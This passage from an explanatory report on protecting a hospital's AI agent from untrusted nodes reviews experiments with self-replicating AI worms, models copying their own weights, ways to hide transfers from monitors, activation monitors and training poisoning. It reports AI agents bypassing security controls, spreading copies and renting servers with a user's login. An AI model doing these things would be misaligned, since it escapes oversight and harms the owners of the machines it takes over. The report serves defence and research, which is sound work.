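A simple monitor starts from the same calculation as abliteration, a difference between two averages, but uses the resulting direction *v* to detect some kind of behaviour instead of removing it. For new activations *h*, the monitor computes

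score = v · h

and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The operator sets the threshold on examples that played no part in finding the direction. A low threshold catches more bad behaviour but produces more false alarms. If the hospital's agent handles 1,000 messages a day and the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones, someone has to look at about ten of them every day.

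Papadopoulos and colleagues found a direction of this kind in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. They compared mind-virus prompts with plain versions that carried the same belief and the same aim of spreading it. The originals were full of language about resonance, consciousness and protocols, which recurred in the prompts their search produced. Adding this direction to the models' activations made both models much more likely to message other agents.

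That makes the direction a reasonable candidate for a monitor, but the researchers did not build one or measure how many infections it would catch. The originals may also have urged the model to spread the belief more strongly than the plain versions did, and the direction would then partly reflect that difference. Some mind viruses spread well without the mystical language, so a monitor tuned to it could miss them. For now, the hospital could use such a score to choose conversations for a person to review, but it has no good reason to rely on the score to block anything.

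### Operators who don't switch them on

The disposable sandbox was the most effective control that Zhang and colleagues tested, and it already comes with OpenClaw. They looked for it in configuration files that users had published on GitHub. Of the 82 files they could read, none turned on the sandbox and three restricted commands. Another control, used in 51 files, limited who could connect to the agent, but this does not stop a hostile message that arrives in an authorised session. Published files may not be typical, and a careful hospital might do better. Security controls can be tiresome, though, and one user who complained that approving commands took 20 to 30 minutes a day relaxed the setting.

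The warning also works only if the model still follows its instructions. Sonnet 4.6 rejected mind viruses without being warned, apparently because of its training, but an operator can train that resistance out of an open-weight model. Fine-tuning on hospital letters could also weaken it by accident, just as it can weaken refusals, so the hospital should retest both together. Sealed files, memory rules and restricted permissions work without the model's cooperation, but whoever administers the machine can remove them. On the hijacked computer, the intruder can delete the warning, unseal the files and clear every label.

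## Limiting the harm an unknown node can do

The hospital has to rely on machines the intruder doesn't control to protect itself from the computer he hijacked. A boundary defence is a protection enforced outside the node, so it works whatever model the node runs and whatever goal that model pursues. Examples include a firewall on the hospital's network and an internet provider disconnecting an infected customer.

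Defenders should be ready for an open-weight model that spreads copies of itself or of another model from machine to machine. In each of three experiments from 2026, a model did this with nobody steering it after the start.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. Worms like WannaCry, which disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, carry a fixed set of attacks and stop spreading once people patch the flaws they use. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that works out a separate attack for each machine. An unaltered open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single GPU, plans the attacks. Ordinary software splits each attack into stages, records what has failed and passes stolen passwords between copies of the worm. A copy on a machine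 without a GPU sends its prompts to a captured machine that has one.

The researchers, most of them at the University of Toronto, released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, desktops and small devices. On average the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 machines (70 percent) and installed itself on 20.4 (62 percent). The paper gives the first share as 73.8 percent, apparently because it divides by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm found instead of the 33 machines. Only 44 percent of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from faulty attack code. The worm made up for this by retrying difficult machines from several other machines.

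The network was easy to attack because every machine had at least one planted weakness, any machine could contact any other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. The worm did nothing to hide its activity. In the main trials, its model ran on GPUs outside the test network, though in a separate test the worm set up its model on a captured GPU machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts. The trials therefore show that a small open model can plan attacks on weak machines, but not how well it would do on a monitored network with few weak machines.

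The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, including to get around security controls on the machine it was running on, an observation that doesn't depend on how weak the machines were. Guan and colleagues therefore did not treat its logs as proof and probed each machine directly.

### Models that copy their own weights

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research tested whether a model could install a working copy of itself on a machine it had broken into. They gave an agent the address of a server running a flawed web application. The agent had to find the flaw, extract login details, copy the weights and the surrounding software, and start the new model. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Closed models can't copy their own weights, so Claude and GPT installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead.

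| Attacking model | Runs refused | Working copy, leaving out refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56% | 33% | 15% |

A defender should plan around the column that excludes refusals, because an operator can train a model not to refuse. Refusals were also inconsistent across targets. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62 percent of runs against the first target, none of 114 against the second and 78 percent against the third.

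The copies could also continue the attack. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started from a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada and spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India, breaking in through a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped it.

These targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive layers, and kept its login details where the flawed application could reveal them. Each also needed enough GPU memory to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable, though they didn't test this. The trend is still worrying, because Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent nine months later.

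### Fifteen television boxes

The third experiment used much cheaper hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a report Anthropic published on 12 October. Anthropic's researchers split Google's open model Gemma4-26B-A4B across 15 off-brand Android television boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 100-word reply would take roughly six minutes.

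In a separate test of spreading, the researchers set up eight simulated Android devices, each with a debugging port that accepted commands without a password. GLM-5.2 got a working model onto all eight in four of five trials, and onto seven in the other. No other open-weight model they tested could finish the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it.

GLM-5.2, however, ran on a separate server because it is far too large for its targets, and it installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on each instead of copying itself. Models that fit on cheap devices can do parts of the job. Qwen3.5-9B set up an inference server on eight of nine types of hardware. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports that its success rate rose from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent when each generation left notes for the next. But nobody has shown a small model completing the whole cycle on real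 consumer devices.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the test an upper bound on real-world success because the break-in was trivial. But Centrum.cz notes that some cheap boxes leave the factory with the port used in the test already open, and that a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Kimwolf has exploited similar boxes.

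Anthropic projects that models of around 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026. Tom's Hardware is sceptical, partly because of speed. At the boxes' measured pace, setting up a small model on a new device would take at least 28 hours, so infecting two million devices, roughly the size of Kimwolf, would take about 6,300 years of agents' working time. But the copies would work in parallel. If every copy made another one every 28 hours, a single copy would become two million in about 25 days. Real copies would often fail or run out of targets, but slowness alone isn't much protection.

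### Enforcing limits from outside

The Toronto researchers faced a problem much like the hospital's, since they had to keep a hostile agent from reaching anyone else. They assumed the worm could defeat any protection on its own machine, so they put the limits on the servers that hosted the virtual machines. The network blocked all outgoing traffic the researchers hadn't expressly allowed. A separate service offered stored copies of software packages, so that the worm seemed to have internet access. Further rules closed the remaining routes out, and a cryptographic check kept the worm from starting by accident outside the laboratory.

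The worm never escaped in the equivalent of 105 days of running. This is encouraging, but the researchers controlled the whole network and could block nearly everything, whereas a hospital has to let email in and letters out.

The table separates what researchers have measured about each defence from what they only recommend or expect.

| Boundary defence | What the attacker loses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
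| Patching | Known flaws | Recommended, with measurements only of attacks on unpatched machines |
| Network segmentation | Routes to other machines | Recommended, but the Toronto network was undivided |
| Short-lived, narrow credentials | The use of stolen passwords and keys | No test in the three experiments |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Ways to send out data or attacks | Held in the Toronto laboratory, without a comparison |
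| Rate limits | The number of attempts | No test in the three experiments |
| Treating messages as data | The ability to give orders | Tested as an instruction to the agent, which often failed |
| Quarantine by an internet provider | The connection | Measured with and without it, on an older botnet |

A patch removes a flaw for every attacker, whatever model planned the attack, but it has to arrive in time. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, and gave the worm public information about them. The worm gained administrator access in 41 of 67 attempts. Patches don't fix default passwords or careless settings, and the worm succeeded against these weaknesses about as often as against catalogued software flaws (55 percent compared with 52).

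Segmentation divides a network so that each machine can open connections only to the few others its job requires. The Toronto network had 1,056 one-way routes between machines. Eleven closed segments of three machines each would have had 66. This lowers the worm's reproduction number, the average number of further nodes that one compromised node compromises. If a node can reach *n* others and takes over each with probability *p*, the reproduction number is

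R = n × p

and an outbreak tends to die out when R is below 1. With 32 machines in reach, *p* would have to be under about 3 percent. With two in reach, anything under 50 percent is enough, and even if the worm always succeeds, it gets only those two. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic segmentation would limit their worm substantially. That is a reasonable expectation, but real segments often share a login server or a backup system, and whoever takes over one of those can reach them all.

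Narrow credentials limit what an intruder can gain from a break-in. In the Toronto trials, each copy of the worm shared the passwords it found, so another copy could use them moments later. Under the zero-trust rule of one record per session, an intruder who steals the agent's key can read only one record, and a key found in the previous day's log no longer works. Narrow credentials help less against flaws that let an attacker run commands directly. On the second of Palisade's targets, the agent got administrator access in 107 of 114 runs but logged in with stolen details in only 90.

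Limits on outgoing traffic mainly protect other people from the hospital's server. The server needs to contact the records system, the mail server and little else, so the network can block every other address. An intruder who captures the server then can't use it to attack a clinic across town. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) describes evaluation incidents in which the models exploited weak passwords, and a limit like this would also have protected the organisations affected. An intruder could still try to use a channel the hospital has to leave open, such as by emailing patient notes out through the mail server.

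A rate limit works because attackers usually need many attempts. Suppose that each hostile message has a 1 percent chance of misleading the hospital's agent. The chance that at least one of *n* messages works is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is almost 100 percent for 1,000 messages and 18 percent for 20. A limit on each sender fails if the attacker has thousands of senders, as the owner of a botnet does. The hospital would then need one limit for all unknown senders together, and an attacker could use up the allowance and keep real patients out.

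Treating every incoming message as data means that nothing in it can become an instruction. The AgentWorm tests showed that just asking the agent to do this isn't enough. It is safer to have an ordinary program pass on only a few checked fields, as in the appointments example in the last section. An eight-digit patient number, a date in the next year and one of 20 reasons for a visit together carry about 39 bits of information, as much as five characters of text. An attacker can't fit an order to copy every patient letter into those fields, but could still make a false booking in somebody else's name.

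### Cutting off infected machines

When the other measures fail, somebody can disconnect the machine. This is the only boundary defence here with a measured effect. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that an internet provider quarantined customers whose devices belonged to Mirai, a botnet from 2016. Among quarantined customers, 92 percent of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74 percent among customers who received no notification.

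Mirai was an easy case because it was stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. This probably explains why so many infections disappeared without any help. A model that saves its weights to disk would survive a restart. Two weeks is also long compared with the 30 to 60 minutes each copy took in Palisade's tests.

### Watching traffic and hardware

Defenders have to notice a machine before they can cut it off. A model that copies its own weights has to move a lot of data, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Air and colleagues list large transfers as a warning sign, along with unusual GPU use, new inference servers and network scans. The Toronto worm also left recognisable traces. Its copies connected back to other machines on unusual ports, added their own login keys and tried the same credentials on one machine after another. But its makers gave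 it no way to hide, and a criminal's version might delete logs and imitate normal traffic.

Air and colleagues give four reasons why detection is hard in practice:

- Agents moved the weights in several different ways, including downloading them afresh from Hugging Face.
- They set up each copy differently, so there was no standard arrangement of files to search for.
- Large model transfers and busy GPUs are routine at organisations that work with AI.
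- Copies appear faster than people can respond, while the median organisation takes 10 days to detect an intrusion.

The first three problems are less serious for the hospital than for an AI company. The hospital's network equipment can measure how much data a machine moves, whatever the method or file names, and there is no good reason for a reception desk's computer to receive 119 gigabytes. The fourth is just as serious for the hospital. Even the Toronto worm, which took about five days to reach half its network, would have finished its week-long run before the median organisation noticed it.

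An attacker can hide a transfer by slowing it down, but each copy then takes longer. Spread over 30 days, 119 gigabytes comes to less than 0.4 megabits per second, which would be hard to spot on a busy network. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* describes this trade-off between stealth and speed as favouring the defender. A cap on volume forces the attacker to make that trade-off. At 10 megabits per second, the same transfer takes more than 26 hours.

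Some agents can copy themselves without moving any weights. *personality self replicators* describes agents that copy only the text files containing their identity and memories, then restart on another machine with freshly installed software. A megabyte of text crosses a 10-megabit connection in under a second. Monitoring for large transfers would miss this, so the hospital would have to rely on its list of permitted addresses.

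Readings are harder to fake when the defender takes them from outside the machine. An intruder with administrator access can make a computer report that its GPU is idle, but he can't as easily change what a power meter shows or what a cloud host measures from outside the virtual machine.

None of the three experiments tested a detector. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many such test environments to "soft jelly". He expects much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. He may well be right about companies that have it, but most owners of cheap television boxes have no such monitoring.

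### Limiting any one neighbour's influence

The hospital's agent may also work with outside agents, for example to agree with several clinics on how to divide appointments. A hostile agent in such a group can do harm by persuading the others, without breaking into anything, so each agent should limit how much weight it gives to any one other agent.

A standard model of how opinions spread shows what such a limit can do. Give each agent a view between 0 (reject a proposal) and 1 (accept it). In every round, an honest agent's new view is

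a × (its original view) + (1 − a) × (the weighted average of its neighbours' views)

Here *a* measures how firmly the agent holds to its starting point. Suppose that the honest agents all start at 0, while one hostile neighbour always answers 1 and gets a share *w* of each honest agent's attention. The honest agents' views settle at

(1 − a)w / (a + (1 − a)w)

| How firmly agents hold their original view (a) | Hostile neighbour has 50% of the weight | 10% | 2% |
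|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slightly (0.1) | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Fairly firmly (0.5) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The first row matters most. If nothing anchors the honest agents to their original views, a single neighbour whose view never changes will eventually bring them round to it, however little weight they give it. Lowering that weight only delays the result. The hospital should therefore cap the weight and also have its agent reread its own instructions and records in every round, which has a similar effect to raising *a*.

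These figures come from a calculation, but real agents exchange text, and no instruction can make a language model give a message exactly 2 percent of its attention. Ordinary software can enforce a limit when the answers are numbers or choices. If five clinics report 4, 5, 5, 6 and 900 free appointments, the average is 184 but the median is 5. As long as fewer than half of the reports are hostile, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest ones.

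Neither method helps if a single message is enough to trigger a harmful action, as AgentWorm's was. Both also fail if one attacker runs many of the neighbours. An attacker with fifty nodes, each holding 2 percent of the weight, controls all of it. To prevent this, the hospital would have to cap each operator's weight instead of each node's, which requires knowing who the operators are.

### Hubs, hosts and network providers

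Some of the help has to come from companies that are neither the node's operator nor its victim.

| Third party | What it can do | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Remove a model's page or close an uploader's account | Copies that people or agents already have |
| Cloud host | Check who is renting, and switch a machine off | Machines at other hosts or in private hands |
| Network provider | Disconnect or quarantine a customer | Other providers' customers, and the content of encrypted traffic |
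| Seller of hosted AI models | Cancel a stolen key | Models on the attacker's own hardware |

A hub has the least control over a model that is already spreading. In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it was on. In a smaller share, it downloaded them from Hugging Face without any suggestion from the researchers, and Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. Taking down the model's page would have stopped only those downloads, and would also have inconvenienced everyone who used the model honestly. A takedown makes more sense for a model whose safeguards have been removed, because removing it from the hub makes the file harder to find, but anyone who has a copy can upload it again.

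Cloud hosts are better placed because they control the machine underneath the customer's software. They can switch it off whatever the model running on it does, as the Toronto researchers could. In Palisade's demonstration, though, the four machines belonged to three companies. Each company could have shut down only its own machines, and had less than three hours to notice.

Hosts can also check identities before they rent out a machine. This deters people who don't want to give a name or a traceable payment, but it does little against an agent that uses somebody else's account. In the example in *personality self replicators*, a woman asks her agent to copy itself, and while she sleeps it rents a server with her cloud login. An agent acting without her permission would use the same login, and the cloud company would see an ordinary order from a customer it had already checked. The company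 could ask her to confirm each new server on her phone, which would stop such an agent unless it could also use the phone.

RepliBench is a set of tasks that a self-replicating agent would have to manage, and obtaining computers is one of the four areas it covers. Black, Stickland and colleagues used it in 2025 to test five leading models. They judged that the models posed no credible threat yet, but succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving quickly. Air and colleagues point out that RepliBench scored the tasks separately. In their own tests, agents had to break into a machine and then copy themselves, but never had to rent a machine or pass an identity check.

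A company that sells access to hosted models has more control over an agent that relies on them than over one that carries its own weights. TechRadar reports that Anthropic also considered replicators that steal people's credentials and use them to run on commercial AI services. The service can cancel the stolen credentials, and the agent then can't use the model until it finds others. The Toronto worm was designed to run without such a service, so no provider could cut it off this way.

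When devices in people's homes are hijacked, the internet provider is often the only third party with any control over them. The owner suspects nothing and the manufacturer may be impossible to contact, but the provider can write to the owner or cut the connection, though only for its own customers. La Nouvelle Tribune quotes Anthropic's warning that a replicator of this kind would have no central point to switch off, so slowing one would require many providers in many countries to act.

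### The cost to honest users

Critics can fairly object that much of the burden of boundary defences falls on honest people. Suppose an internet provider has a million customers, 1,000 of whom have an infected device. Its detector catches 95 percent of the infections and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other customers. If the provider quarantined everyone flagged, it would cut off 950 infected customers and 9,990 uninfected ones, so 91 percent of the people it cut off would have no infected device. Some might be small clinics that lose their appointment systems for a day.

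Much of this disruption is avoidable. With a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent, the same provider would quarantine about 100 healthy customers. It could also start with a warning or a slower connection, and disconnect only machines that are actively attacking others. In the hospital, the disruption depends on what the other side needs to do. A patient who books a visit through a three-box form will hardly notice the restriction, but it will get in the way every day for a partner clinic that needs to send long referral letters, and somebody will eventually ask for an exception.

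Boundary defences also can't reliably detect false information in a message. An intruder who takes over the clinic's server can send a referral that gives the wrong dose of a drug but is in the right format, comes from a permitted address and stays within the rate limit. A firewall won't stop it, and a filter that reads the text might catch an absurd dose but would miss a plausible one. If a message could harm a patient, the hospital has to check the facts through another channel, for example by having a nurse ring the clinic on a number the hospital already has.

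A hospital can block many dangerous actions without interpreting language or knowing what the model behind them was told. For example, a television box has no reason to contact 30 machines on the hospital's network, and a letter-writing agent doesn't need 500 patient records in a minute. It makes sense to put strict limits on actions like these first, because few honest users will run into them, and to save staff time for the referrals.

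## Checking what a remote node is running

Boundary defences don't rely on any assumptions about the machine on the other side, so they are safe but restrictive. If the stranger selling inference could prove what his machine was running, the hospital might send him work it now keeps in its own server room. Such evidence might let the hospital check his machine's configuration without taking his word, though it can't make him honest.

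### Asking the hardware

Confidential computing runs software in a part of a machine that the machine's own administrator can't read or alter, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version in which an Intel processor isolates a whole virtual machine and an Nvidia GPU extends the isolation to its own memory. If the stranger had such a machine, the hospital could check it as follows:

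1. The processor starts a virtual machine, encrypts its memory with keys the seller never holds, and takes a hash of the software as it loads.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode, and the machine encrypts everything that passes between the two chips.
3. The processor signs the hash with a key rooted in its hardware, and the GPU produces a signed report of its own. Both include a random number from the hospital, so the seller can't replay yesterday's evidence.
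4. The hospital traces the signatures back to the chip makers and compares the hashes with the values it expects.
5. If everything matches, the hospital sends its notes over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine.

The hash also has to cover the weights. For example, the measured software can check the weights file before loading it, as the hospital does on its own server.

Hardware attestation proves to anyone who accepts the hardware makers' keys that particular software loaded at launch. It slows the machine somewhat and rules out cheap hardware. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Snewin and colleagues, 2025) cites a slowdown of up to a factor of two for processors and notes that the high-end H100 was Nvidia's first GPU with the feature.

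The trust anchor is the chip and its maker, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what this anchor can't support. Confidential computing should stop the seller from reading the virtual machine's memory or attaching debugging tools to it. It doesn't protect against:

- a malicious software image from the model's provider
- vulnerable code inside the virtual machine
- an application that logs its own inputs
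- a compromised administrator of the service that checks the evidence or releases keys
- side channels, such as timing differences that leak secrets
- physical attack
- a seller who switches the machine off

Physical attack matters most here because the stranger has physical access to the machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) cites two attacks from 2026, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that insert a device between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM paper describes its device as low-cost. The encrypted connection is another possible weak point. *TEE Anchor* (2026) cites a high-severity 2026 flaw in attested TLS, which ties a connection to the machine that supplied the evidence.

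*TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for a machine to reduce the risk of physical attack, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) looks for evidence of which data centre a virtual machine is in. Each would be useful for a server at a known cloud company but would do little for a machine in the stranger's spare room. With the cloud server, the hospital would be trusting the company's guards as well as the chip.

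### Fingerprints of activations

A seller without such a chip can offer evidence from the model's own calculations. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed a compact fingerprint of a model's activations. Every 32 tokens, the seller's software takes the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer. It then finds a polynomial P and a whole number m such that

P(position mod m) = value

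for all 128. The polynomial's coefficients and m fit into 258 bytes.

The checker runs its own copy of the model over the prompt and reply, finds the 128 largest values and compares them with those the polynomial gives. GPUs round numbers differently, so some differences are normal, though rounding affects large values least. The checker therefore rejects a reply only if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if their remaining digits differ too much on average.

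| What the seller did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Ran the right model on other GPUs or with other software | At most 28 |
| Added a short instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added an instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

Making the fingerprint adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. Only someone who has the weights and the hardware to run them can check the proof, but checking is faster than generating the reply. With an open-weight model, the hospital could check the proof itself.

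Ong and colleagues report perfect detection with no false alarms. However, they chose their thresholds using some of the same tests, so the method may do worse on new models or hardware. The detection margin was also small when the seller compressed the model to eight bits per number, which is an obvious way to save money. They expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a swapped model, and a slight change might well be dangerous, since 51 examples can remove a model's refusals.

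A matching fingerprint also doesn't prove that the model wrote the reply. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, point out that a dishonest seller could write any text, run the right model over it afterwards and submit the resulting fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge one version of this attack, in which a cheap model writes the reply and the expensive one only reads it.

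A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without anyone repeating it, would be a stronger check but far too slow. Ong and colleagues calculate from an earlier system's figures that proving one 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days.

The hospital can check a random sample of replies to catch a seller who cheats often. If he cheats on a tenth of replies to cut costs, 50 random checks will catch him at least once 99.5 percent of the time, assuming the check itself never fails. Spot checks work badly against a seller who is waiting for a particular patient. If he alters one referral letter in 10,000, the same 50 checks will catch him only 0.5 percent of the time.

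### Paying other nodes to check

A buyer without enough hardware can have other nodes do the checking. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which the same machines write replies and check each other's. A random draw picks several verifiers for a reply. Each verifier adds the reply to the prompt, runs the model over the whole text in a single pass, and compares the resulting activations with those committed to by the node that wrote the reply.

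Because most replies are honest, a verifier could approve them all without checking and usually be right. To prevent this, each verifier must also submit activations from randomly chosen positions, and must commit to its values before seeing anyone else's. A program on a blockchain compares the values, allows for rounding and penalises nodes that deviate. Jobs look the same whether a node is writing or checking, so it can't choose to be honest in one role and cheat in the other.

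The result is evidence for anyone who reads the public record, while a TOPLOC fingerprint convinces fewer people. The buyer has to trust that most verifiers in the network are honest. Even if 70 percent are, dishonest verifiers will hold a majority in about 22 percent of random groups of three. VeriLLM therefore allows one appeal to a fresh group. Wang and colleagues use game theory to argue that the possibility of an appeal is enough to make honest voting the best strategy.

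They put the cost of checking at about 1 percent of the cost of inference. The saving is real, since a GPU reads a finished text much faster than it writes one, but the figure assumes very long replies. Wang and colleagues give the ratio as

prompt tokens / (prompt tokens + reply tokens)

which equals 1 percent only when the reply is 99 times as long as the prompt. For 2,000 tokens of patient notes and a 500-token letter, the same formula gives 80 percent. The first node also reads the notes in one fast pass, so the verifier saves only on the writing.

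Every verifier also sees the prompt, so the hospital would have to show patient notes to several more strangers to check one node.

### Voting

The hospital could also send the same request to several sellers and accept the majority answer. If it trusts its own count of the answers, it needs 2f + 1 sellers to outvote f dishonest ones. This method requires several full runs, and the hospital has to trust that most of the sellers are honest.

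Checking what a remote node is running is harder when the nodes have to agree among themselves, because a faulty node can send conflicting messages to different neighbours. Engineers call this a Byzantine fault. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980) that, without signatures, a network needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to reach agreement when f of them are faulty in this way.

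Suppose a hospital and two clinics must agree on whether to close a shared appointment list, and any one of them may be lying. Clinic A tells the hospital to close the list, but clinic B reports that A told it to keep the list open. The hospital can't tell whether A sent two different messages or B made one up. With a fourth node, the hospital would have a third account of what A said and could follow the majority. Signatures also solve this problem, because B can't forge a signed message from A.

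Agreement of this kind slows a system down considerably. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) applied it to a registry that decides which agents may contact each other. For the most common requests, the registry handled only about 1 percent of its usual traffic. It handled about 95 percent with log monitoring instead, and about 85 percent when agents sent it test requests. Both of these methods detect a dishonest registry but don't prevent every bad decision. The hospital might accept the slower agreement system for a few important permissions but not for every message.

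Another problem with voting on text is that honest copies of a model can word the same answer differently. Yuan and colleagues tried comparing meanings instead. They asked three models 20 factual questions 25 times each and turned every answer into a list of 1,536 numbers. The distance between the models' average answers was 32 to 65 times the scatter within one model's answers.

That comparison overstates how well the method separates models, because the paper's formulas give the scatter as an average per number but the distance as a combination of all 1,536. Measured the same way as the distance, the scatter in one model's answers is up to about 0.24, while the averages for different models are 0.16 to 0.31 apart. Repeated questions can still tell the models apart, but a single answer often won't. The method also looks for nodes that differ from their peers, so if most nodes ran the wrong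 model, it would flag the honest ones.

### Text the right model could have written

Checks of this kind matter more when nodes learn from each other. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied a decentralised form of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method. Each node writes several answers to a question and shares them as text. Every node then scores all the answers and trains its own copy of the model on them. An answer with reward r gets the weight

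A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, so a hostile node can add something harmful to a correct solution, and the honest models learn both.

In the main experiments, a quarter of the answers came from a hostile node, and the honest models had 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues tried two defences. The first ran each incoming answer through the receiver's own model and rejected it if any token was outside that model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The second used a larger model to judge whether the answer was correct and free of malicious content.

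| What the hostile node taught | Result without a defence | Token-probability check | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly all answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Use of an outside code library | In over half of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That 2 and 2 make 5 | In about 90% of answers | Missed it | Honest models learned it, then unlearned it after round 50 |
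| Needless length | Answers more than doubled in length | Missed it | Missed it |

The false sum probably passed the check because a small model ranks "5" among its 50 most likely continuations. The long answers passed because the right model had written them. The attacker asked it the same question 80 times and submitted the longest answer that earned the highest reward.

The check takes little compute but requires every node to have the same model. The judge works when nodes have different models, but in tests it rejected about a quarter of good solutions. Blagoev and colleagues suggest, but did not build, a stricter check that uses public random seeds and exactly reproducible arithmetic. A node could then regenerate each answer and reject any that differed by even one token.

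### What a perfect proof leaves out

Suppose the stranger could prove that his machine ran GLM-5.2 on a certain prompt and that the reply is exactly what the model wrote. The hospital would know that he hadn't swapped or compressed the model, but not whether GLM-5.2 is safe. The proof would be just as valid if somebody had planted a backdoor in the model before it was published, or if the prompt included an email with hostile instructions and the model obeyed them. GLM-5.2 never refused CAISI's exploit-writing tasks, so the intruder on the hijacked computer could get a valid proof that an unaltered model had written his attack code.

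The proof also covers only the attested part of the machine. A second virtual machine on the same hardware could be scanning the hospital's network. Yuan and colleagues also note that a TEE can show that a model is running without showing that the server uses it to answer requests.

Developers can close that last gap by attesting each reply. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a measured program runs the agent and passes all its inputs and outputs through a known guardrail. For each request x and response r, the hardware signs the program's measurement together with

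d = Hash(x, r)

so the user can check that this response to this request went through the guardrail. The developer can keep the agent itself private. The signature doesn't show that the guardrail was any good, and a harmful response that the guardrail failed to recognise would carry a valid signature too.

### Models that nobody can take apart

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a decentralised network in which strangers train and run a model together without any of them obtaining a full copy. The network could charge for access and share the revenue. Such a model is not open-weight, because nobody can download it, but the operators of the machines it runs on may be just as unknown as those running open-weight models.

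Each participant holds one stage, a block of consecutive layers. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until he had collected every stage, so the network keeps changing the weights. Let V be the last weight matrix in one stage and U the first in the next. The network picks a random invertible matrix T, replaces V with VT and U with T⁻¹U, and discards T. Because

(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

the model gives the same answers as before, but a stage collected before the change no longer fits one collected later.

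In simulations with models of about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 such changes barely changed the models' predictions. An attacker who joined mismatched stages and retrained the result needed at least 60 percent of the computing needed to train from scratch. Making a change every 30 seconds added about 3 percent to response time and 10 percent to memory use. Long and colleagues ran everything on a single machine, and their protection weakens if many participants are dishonest.

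The same changes defeat most of the checks described so far. A hash of a stage is out of date within 30 seconds. No participant can re-run a reply, because none has a complete copy of the model. An activation monitor that looks for a fixed direction stops working, because each change turns the activations *h* into *hT*. Outsiders can still ask the model questions and study its answers. Hardware attestation could show that participants run the official software, but that software is designed to keep the weights hidden.

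Long and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help people host harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". The network keeps several copies of each stage, so shutting the model down would mean stopping every copy of at least one stage. They suggest that participants jointly monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. This safeguard is weak because the participants would earn money from the use they are meant to police.

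### Attesting a whole agent

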